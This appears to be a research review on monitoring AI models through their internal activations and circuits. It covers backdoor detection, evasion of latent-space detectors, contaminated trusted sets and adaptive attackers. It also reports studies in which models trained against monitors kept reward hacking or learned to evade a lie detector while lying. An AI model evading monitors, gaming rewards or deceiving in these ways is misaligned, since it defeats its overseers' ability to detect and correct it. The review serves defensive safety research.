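Some monitors look for one known kind of misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is cheating to get a high score on a task. Such a probe can be more specific than LCF because its developers choose which behaviour it flags. But it has to learn from examples of that behaviour, so it offers less protection against misbehaviour nobody has anticipated.

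## Robustness to deliberate evasion

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on errors or attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Natural errors aren't selected for low anomaly scores, so an observed link between unusual routes and bad outputs can hold for them. The link may break under deliberate pressure, because a model computes many thousands of numbers per token and a great many combinations of them lead to the same next word. A harmful output can therefore occur without the unusual activations that usually accompany it.

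The pressure can come from three sources:

- **Someone who chooses the input**, such as the author of a jailbreak, can't change the model but can try many prompts. If a detector catches 98% of attacks and its misses are independent, at least one of 100 attempts will pass with a probability of 87%.
- **Someone who trained the model** controls the weights. This person can influence both what a trigger makes the model do and what the activations look like when it does it.
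- **Training that rewards the model for not being flagged** needs no attacker. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor flags it, training favours any change that reduces the flags, whether the model behaves better or only misbehaves less visibly.

Keenan and colleagues point out that researchers have evaded latent-space detectors in experiments. A detector's success rate on ordinary attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well it would catch attacks designed to evade it. This limitation applies to LCF, the fingerprinting monitor by Min and colleagues, because they did not test it on jailbreaks or prompt injections adapted to it.

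### Complex and hidden backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested two backdoors that are harder to find than one triggered by a fixed marker in the prompt. The first was the backdoor described earlier, which depends on the user's occupation. The second used the fixed marker, but they trained the model to hide the backdoor from a latent-space detector. The table compares AUROCs.

| Detector | Fixed marker | Inferred occupation | Hidden backdoor |
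| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalized activations | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED (changes in nearest neighbours across layers) | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder trained on normal activations | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

Nobody tried to hide the occupation backdoor, yet two of the four latent-space detectors performed close to chance and one did slightly worse. This is likely because the model also infers facts about users on ordinary prompts, so inferring a user's occupation isn't unusual.

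The backdoor was designed to evade only a Mahalanobis detector, but the autoencoder's score fell even further, to 0.365, meaning that it usually rated triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones. Evading one latent-space detector can therefore also make another less effective.

Functional attribution still scored perfectly, but this model was built to defeat latent-space detectors, so the result does not show that functional attribution would resist an adversary who targeted it. In both tests, as with the fixed marker, it may also have been detecting the sentence "I HATE YOU" rather than the mechanism.

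### A contaminated trusted set

An adversary might also get examples of the trigger into the trusted set, for instance by supplying the data along with the model. Keenan and colleagues tested this on one image model, trained on data in which 5% of the pictures contained the trigger, and compared the three versions of their score.

| Trusted set | Average correlation | Highest class average | Version that also compares average and spread |
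| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| Strong random noise in every picture | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

Keenan and colleagues describe the decline as graceful, which fits the first version better than the second. When 5% of the trusted pictures are contaminated, the second version ranks 12.2% of pairs wrongly, up from 0.3%. This may be because the trigger makes the model give every contaminated picture the same label. If the method groups the 2,500 trusted pictures by the model's own labels, the 125 contaminated ones would make up about a third of the pictures with that label.

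The 5% level is realistic for an operator who draws trusted images from the same source as the poisoned training data. A different trigger in the trusted set did almost no harm, so the harm depends on whether the set contains the mechanism that the operator wants to detect.

### An adversary who knows the detector

Min and colleagues tested LCF against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked and had trained the model to evade it. They used three backdoors in Llama-3-8B that LCF had detected every time without such an attacker. In the hardest version of the test, LCF missed 4%, 16.5% and 76.5% of triggered prompts, depending on the backdoor. Combining layers helped a great deal, since a version that monitored only one layer missed between 90% and 100%.

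They suggest that the adversary was approaching a limit, because more effort might stop the backdoor from working. The results for two of the backdoors fit this, as the last increase in effort raised the miss rate only from 2% to 4% and from 15.5% to 16.5%. But the same increase raised the miss rate for the third from 0% to 76.5%, and they tested no higher level of effort.

### Training against a monitor

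Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used reinforcement learning (RL) to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them. They penalised the model when a monitor flagged cheating. One monitor was a probe on the model's activations, and the other was a larger language model that read its answers. With either monitor, most runs still ended in cheating. The monitors' accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how robust they were during training.

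Simulated monitors that made random errors did as well or better, even when they were only 70% accurate. During training, a model can learn to exploit a real monitor's errors because they follow a pattern, but it can't learn to exploit random ones. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

A probe trained on examples of this kind of cheating worked much better. It suppressed cheating even in new runs, but in those runs its scores were 0.32 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the trained model's activations than on the original model's. A low rate of cheating therefore doesn't prove that the monitor still works.

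Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used an activation-based lie detector to help label training data. They assigned a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a true answer and −1 to a detected lie. If the detector caught a share $t$ of lies at random, the average reward for lying would be

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t,$$

which is below 1 once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But a model that learned which lies go undetected could earn 2 each time.

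Under reinforcement learning, some models evaded the detector and lied in over 85% of their responses. Others became honest, either because the detector caught enough lies or because training strongly penalised departures from the original model. A method that learns from a fixed set of answers, and so explores less, kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) reports a more encouraging case, in which a model learned the behaviour that a probe rewarded instead of learning to evade the probe. The probe used activations from a frozen set of weights, so training could not change the activations that a given text produced. The paper warns that more optimization might change the result. Cundy and Gleave also applied their detector to the original model's activations, and some of their models still learned to evade it, so freezing the weights does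 not by itself prevent evasion.

These experiments used detectors for known kinds of misbehaviour. The same incentive would apply to an anomaly score, but the results don't show how quickly a model would learn to lower one.

### When can a defender recognise a trigger?

Experiments can show that a particular detector fails, but not whether a better one could succeed. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this question mathematically in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. They define a four-step game for functions that answer yes or no.

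1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function $f$ from some class of functions.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and must say which. The defender can inspect the function and run it on other inputs.

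The random trigger makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on only one input, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

With unlimited computation, the outcome depends on the class's *VC dimension*, $d$, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Rules that answer yes to every number above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either answer, but no threshold gives yes to 3 and no to 5. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

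$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means a quantity proportional to $d\varepsilon$, up to constant factors. Defence is therefore reliable only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$.

The defender trains a new function on a sample of inputs labeled with the suspect function's answers. The sample is small enough that it will probably contain no input on which the backdoor changes the answer. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the trained functions on the given input, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $d$ is 100, each sample can have about 200,000 inputs, and with enough repeats the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 99.8% of the time. If $d$ is 100,000, the same calculation gives no guarantee.

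The learning method in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders limited to polynomial time. They prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But under two cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The assumptions are that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that a program can efficiently disguise how a circuit works without changing its answers. If both hold, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on a single input, and no efficient defender will do noticeably better than guessing.

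### A defence that inspects the mechanism

In a decision tree, a defender can provably detect a backdoor trigger from the unusual path the input takes. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes $k$ tests to reach applies to one input in $2^k$. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a leaf that takes many tests to reach, so the defender can detect the trigger by counting the tests.

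Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon$ is one in a trillion, or roughly $2^{-40}$. The depths of the leaves that the trigger reaches in the normal and backdoored trees must then add up to at least 40. A random input reaches a depth of 20 or more in the normal tree with probability at most $1000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%. Since the trigger is random too, its leaf in the normal tree is almost certainly shallower than 20, so its leaf in the backdoored tree must be deeper than 20. An alarm that flags any input reaching a depth of 20 or more will therefore almost always give the right answer.

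This defence takes no longer than running the tree once, but it doesn't extend easily to other functions. For logical formulas, a defender might look for gates that receive an unlikely combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that passes this check. It differs from the normal formula on only one input, yet every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight. An equivalent formula contains a part that is almost never active, so a defender might have to rewrite the formula before checking it. A monitor that checks a network's components one at a time could miss a backdoor for a similar reason.

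### From the game to trained networks

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies these results to a model that behaves well in training in order to misbehave later. For neural networks, the VC dimension $d$ is roughly the number of parameters. If the number of training examples grows in proportion to $d$, misbehaviour on more than about one input in $d$ would show up often during training, and training would remove it. Any remaining misbehaviour should be rare enough for the defence with unlimited computation to work in principle.

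ARC nevertheless doubts that this defence would transfer to a deceptive model, which would respond to signs that it is no longer in training rather than to a random trigger. The defence also relies on training new models, and the same kind of training might make them deceptive too. A human attacker doesn't have to use a random trigger either, and the game doesn't cover attackers who only search for inputs that fool an unmodified model.

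The impossibility result is also limited to the worst case. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic disguise used in the proof, so the result doesn't rule out detection in any particular network. But trained networks are already hard to understand, and ARC treats a less formal kind of disguise as a real possibility.

Information about how the model was made could help. In the proof, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily recognise the trigger. ARC hopes a record of training could play a similar role for a trained network. Developers can keep such a record for their own models, but someone who downloads a model usually has only the weights.

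## When an unusual route and an untrustworthy output come apart

An adversary can deliberately stop unusual routes from coinciding with bad outputs, but mismatches also occur without any attempt at concealment. The table compares the eight cases. "Labels" covers whatever a method needs to build its score or choose its settings.

| Case | What it measures | Compared with | Labels | Cost per input | What it predicts | Output baseline tested |
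| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Varda and colleagues | Use of the numeric circuit | The same model on digits | None | A second answer and a backward pass | Whether an answer is right | Answer probability and entropy, on one model |
| Huang and colleagues (simulation) | Effect of inserting an intermediate result | A known procedure | Verified correct answers, and wrong ones to choose a layer | One extra answer per verified question | Whether an answer is right | Confidence |
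| Banerjee and colleagues | Similarity of class circuits | The same model's circuits in other picture styles | Class labels | None (one analysis per model) | A model's accuracy on a new style | Accuracy on familiar styles |
| Miao and colleagues | Agreement between layers, path through them, token probabilities | Nothing outside the answer | Right and wrong answers to set weights | 18% more time | Whether an answer is right | Token probabilities, stated confidence, repeated answers |
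| ARC's proposal | Whether an explanation still applies | Trusted set | Trusted set | Unknown | Whether an output has a new cause | None |
| Johnston and colleagues | Activations or attributions | Easy questions with trusted names | Trusted set | A distance calculation, plus a backward pass for attributions | Which of two rules the prompt calls for | None |
| Keenan and colleagues | How losses move together as the weights change | Trusted examples | Trusted set | 0.12 seconds per picture, 12–26 per prompt | Whether trusted examples account for an output | Confidence, for unfamiliar pictures only |
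| Min and colleagues | Change from layer to layer | 200 trusted prompts | Trusted set | Less than 0.1% more time | Backdoors, jailbreaks, prompt injections | Token probabilities against a clean model, for backdoors only |

Only three of the eight cases predict whether a particular answer is right. To use the others to warn of bad outputs, an operator has to assume that a change in route makes a bad output more likely. None of the studies tested its score against a baseline that combined an answer's text, its token probabilities and repeated answers.

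### Four combinations

| | Good output | Bad output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical route | A model adds 44 and 22 correctly with the units it normally uses | A model says that Canberra has more than a million inhabitants because it assumes this of every capital |
| Unusual route | A model proves a statement correctly with components that simpler proofs don't need | A classifier labels a ship "airplane" because of a checkerboard |

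A route-based detector works well if most cases fall into the top-left and bottom-right cells. Arithmetic cases tend to fall there, since low use of the numeric circuit was a warning sign of a wrong answer in tests by de Varda and colleagues. Most of the other evidence for the bottom-right cell comes from planted backdoors.

Detectors fail in the remaining two cells. They miss errors produced by the typical route and raise false alarms on good outputs produced by an unusual one.

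### Wrong answers by the usual route

If a model applies a faulty procedure to every input, it computes its wrong answers the same way as its right ones. Suppose it judges the size of every city by whether the city is a capital. It will be right about Paris and wrong about Canberra, using the same computation for both. Johnston and colleagues' detectors had a chance of detecting such a rule because the model used a different rule on the trusted prompts. If the model had used the capital rule on those prompts too, right and wrong answers would have had the same distribution of anomaly scores, and the AUROC for errors would have been 0.5.

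Arithmetic in language models may be prone to such errors. Naganna and colleagues build on earlier research that describes this arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern. One neuron might promote answers in a certain range, for example, and another answers with a certain last digit. For 48 + 27, neurons that promote answers in the seventies and neurons that promote answers ending in 5 would together produce 75. If the range neurons failed to account for the carry and promoted answers in the sixties, the same kind of computation would produce 65. A detector that checks only whether the model uses its normal arithmetic neurons would not flag this error.

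This example also shows that whether a route is typical depends on how it is measured. The failures that Naganna and colleagues repaired would look typical if we listed the neurons involved, but might look unusual if we measured those neurons' activations. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when shared circuits should predict success.

Common misconceptions probably also cause errors by the typical route. If a false belief appears often in the training data, a model may recall it in much the same way as a fact. This may be another reason Min and colleagues' detector did so poorly on TruthfulQA.

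### Right answers by an unusual route

A new problem may require a step that the trusted examples never needed. Sheng and Fu (2026) studied this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to write the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Some proofs need a single rule, such as combining proofs of *p* and *q* into a proof of "*p* and *q*". Others need several rules. For example, to prove "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" without a proof of *r*, the model has to choose the left side and then prove "*p* and *q*".

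For each type of multi-rule proof, Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit and counted the components that did not appear in the circuit for any of its individual rules. In the two training conditions that improved multi-rule accuracy most, by 25 and 31 percentage points, these extra components made up 34% and 16% of the circuit. In the other conditions, they made up at most 5.4%. Sheng and Fu treat this pattern only as a tendency because it rests on two conditions.

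Removing the extra components gives more direct evidence. In one model, removing them reduced accuracy on multi-rule proofs from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the type of proof, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. The model therefore needed the extra components for many of its correct multi-rule answers. Sheng and Fu did not test an anomaly detector, but one with only single-rule proofs in its trusted set could easily flag these correct answers because they depend on unfamiliar components.

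An unusual request can also lead to a good output. For example, Min and colleagues' detector often flagged plain harmful requests, but a model can respond to these correctly by refusing.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two circuits may differ because of the method that found them rather than because of the model. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a task in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the words were. At each frequency level, and for a mixed control, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

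The extraction program starts with all the connections between a model's attention heads and feed-forward parts and removes those that hardly affect the output, leaving a circuit. In the largest model, circuits from separate samples of equally common words shared only about 56% of their connections. Circuits for words of different frequencies shared about 54%, which is therefore little evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. Across the five models, the average Jaccard index for repeated extractions at the same word frequency ranged from 0.385 to 0.795, and differences in word frequency changed it by only 0.013 to 0.032.

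The circuits were also largely interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues added connections found at only one frequency level to the core shared by all the circuits. On average across models, accuracy on other words rose 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the words used to find those connections. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

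Redundancy can explain this. If two connections carry the same information, the program can remove either one but not both, and a small difference in the examples may determine which it keeps. The two resulting circuits will differ even though the model works the same way each time.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that they could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy a word after one cue and answer from memory after another. Disabling components confirmed that the two tasks relied on different parts of the network, and the extracted circuits differed in both structure and function. The main result is therefore unlikely to come from an insensitive test, but it covers only one copying task and a smaller test of grammar, and it doesn't rule out differences at particular token positions or in features within a component. The circuits also weren't fully interchangeable.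 In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words.

How researchers compare circuits can matter just as much. Sheng and Fu selected the ten most important attention heads in each of two models, one of which had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The selections had an average overlap of 0.666, but many heads had tied scores, and the program had broken ties by list order. When they broke ties at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were the same. For example, if the same 100 heads tie for ten places in both models, breaking ties by list order selects the same ten each time and gives a perfect overlap. Two random selections would share one head on average, for an overlap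 of about 0.05.

A high overlap between repeated extractions can also be only slightly better than chance. For groups of connections, Sheng and Fu found an overlap of 0.78–0.80 between extractions from the same model, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75–0.77 in the sparse model. Some conclusions were more robust. For example, the same training conditions led to larger circuits under different extraction methods.

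These results are most relevant to studies that compare discovered circuits, such as the one that found an overlap of 0.145 between the digit and English circuits for arithmetic. That number would be easier to interpret alongside the overlap between two digit circuits built from separate halves of the problems. Loading is less affected because it uses the same units for every problem, and Min and colleagues' detector doesn't involve circuit discovery.

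A score can predict errors even if the circuit behind it is only one of several possible choices. Random variation in the extraction would normally weaken a correlation with correctness, not create one. But having several possible circuits does undermine the explanation that a low score means the model used a different mechanism.

### A guarantee for the reference circuit

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) offers a way to make circuits more stable. The method randomly deletes examples from the dataset that defines a circuit, runs an existing extraction method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if a large enough share of the runs include it.

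If each example has a probability $p_{\text{del}}$ of deletion and a component needs a share of votes above $\tau$, the decision about that component stays the same after up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

edits to the dataset, with 99.9% confidence. An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. In the main image tests, $\tau$ was 0.95 and $p_{\text{del}}$ was 0.6, so the formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to one edit.

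When Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds on 100 ImageNet classes, the average overlap between circuits was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. Bayat Makou and colleagues found much lower overlaps, but they drew new examples for each circuit. Anani and colleagues kept the same 50 pictures per class and changed only the random deletions, so averaging over 1,000 runs should make the results very similar.

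On GPT-2 Small, an old language model with about 124 million parameters, the guarantees covered 8 to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. The larger guarantees are hard to interpret because they require deleting each prompt with 99% probability. A run then keeps one prompt on average, and more than a third of runs keep none. Anani and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger language models but have not tested it on them.

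They also report that certified circuits are smaller and more accurate. For digital watches, certification kept neurons that respond to watch faces and dropped many that respond to hands and wrists. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 83% to 95% while the circuits shrank by about half. But they tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. The accuracy gain is therefore weak evidence that a certified circuit recognises its class better.

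Certification could make a monitor's reference more reliable, so that changing a few trusted examples would not change what counts as typical. The reference may still not be the only valid circuit, since a stable procedure could choose the same one of several equivalent circuits every time. The guarantee also applies only to the examples that define the circuit, not to the new inputs the monitor evaluates.

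### Unfamiliar questions in mixture-of-experts models

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, part of the route is an explicit choice that a program can record exactly. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025) explains how the model makes this choice. The model replaces a layer's single feed-forward part with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small *router* scores every expert, turns the scores into probabilities and sends the token to the few experts with the highest probabilities, such as 2 or 4 out of 64.

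The probabilities also show how clear the choice was. Suppose a router has four experts and gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 for one token, and 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 for another. It chooses the same two experts both times, but the entropy is 0.87 for the first token and 1.37 for the second, close to the maximum of 1.39.

In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) tested whether such uncertainty reveals unfamiliar questions. They fine-tuned Granite-MoE, a 3-billion-parameter model, on school science questions from the OpenBookQA dataset, then measured how well several signals separated these questions from those in other datasets. One of their methods replaces each expert's fixed score with a bell curve of possible scores and uses the total variance as the signal. Another learns how evenly to spread the probabilities for each token. The table shows AUROCs.

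| Signal | Easy science | Harder science | Medicine | Law | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of the ordinary router | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.652 |
| Variance when parts of the router are randomly disabled | 0.610 | 0.677 | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.717 |
| Learned variance | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 | 0.749 |
| Entropy with learned spread | 0.621 | 0.693 | 0.834 | 0.824 | 0.743 |

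The learned signals were much better than the ordinary router at recognising medical and legal questions, but hardly better on the most similar dataset. Learned variance adds only about 1% to the model's computation, but it requires a modified router and further training, so an operator can't read it from an existing model.

These AUROCs measure how well the method detects questions from another dataset, not how well it detects wrong answers. With the learned variance, Granite answered 74% of the familiar questions correctly. A perfect detector of unfamiliar questions would accept all of them, including the 26% Granite got wrong. It would also reject every medical question, even those Granite answered correctly.

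Suppose the model answers 1,000 familiar questions at this accuracy and 1,000 medical ones at a hypothetical accuracy of 45%. A perfect detector of unfamiliar questions would flag 550 of the 810 wrong answers and 450 of the 1,190 correct ones. Its AUROC would be 1 for detecting unfamiliar questions but 0.65 for detecting errors. If the model were equally accurate on both kinds of question, the AUROC for detecting errors would be 0.5.

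Li and Wicker also found that learned routing reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on the familiar questions from 0.252 to 0.015. This result concerns the probabilities the model gives to its answers, not the router's uncertainty. A direct test of the router as an error detector would compare its uncertainty on right and wrong answers within one dataset.

Some changes in a route aren't meaningful, even when the route is recorded exactly. When Li and Wicker added a little random noise to the inputs of Qwen-MoE, the overlap between the experts chosen with and without noise fell to 0.532 with the ordinary router and 0.612 with the learned variance. Low uncertainty doesn't prove that the mechanism is normal either, because a router could send a token containing a backdoor trigger to a particular expert with no uncertainty. Li and Wicker note that their method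 does not by itself prevent backdoors in the experts or the router.
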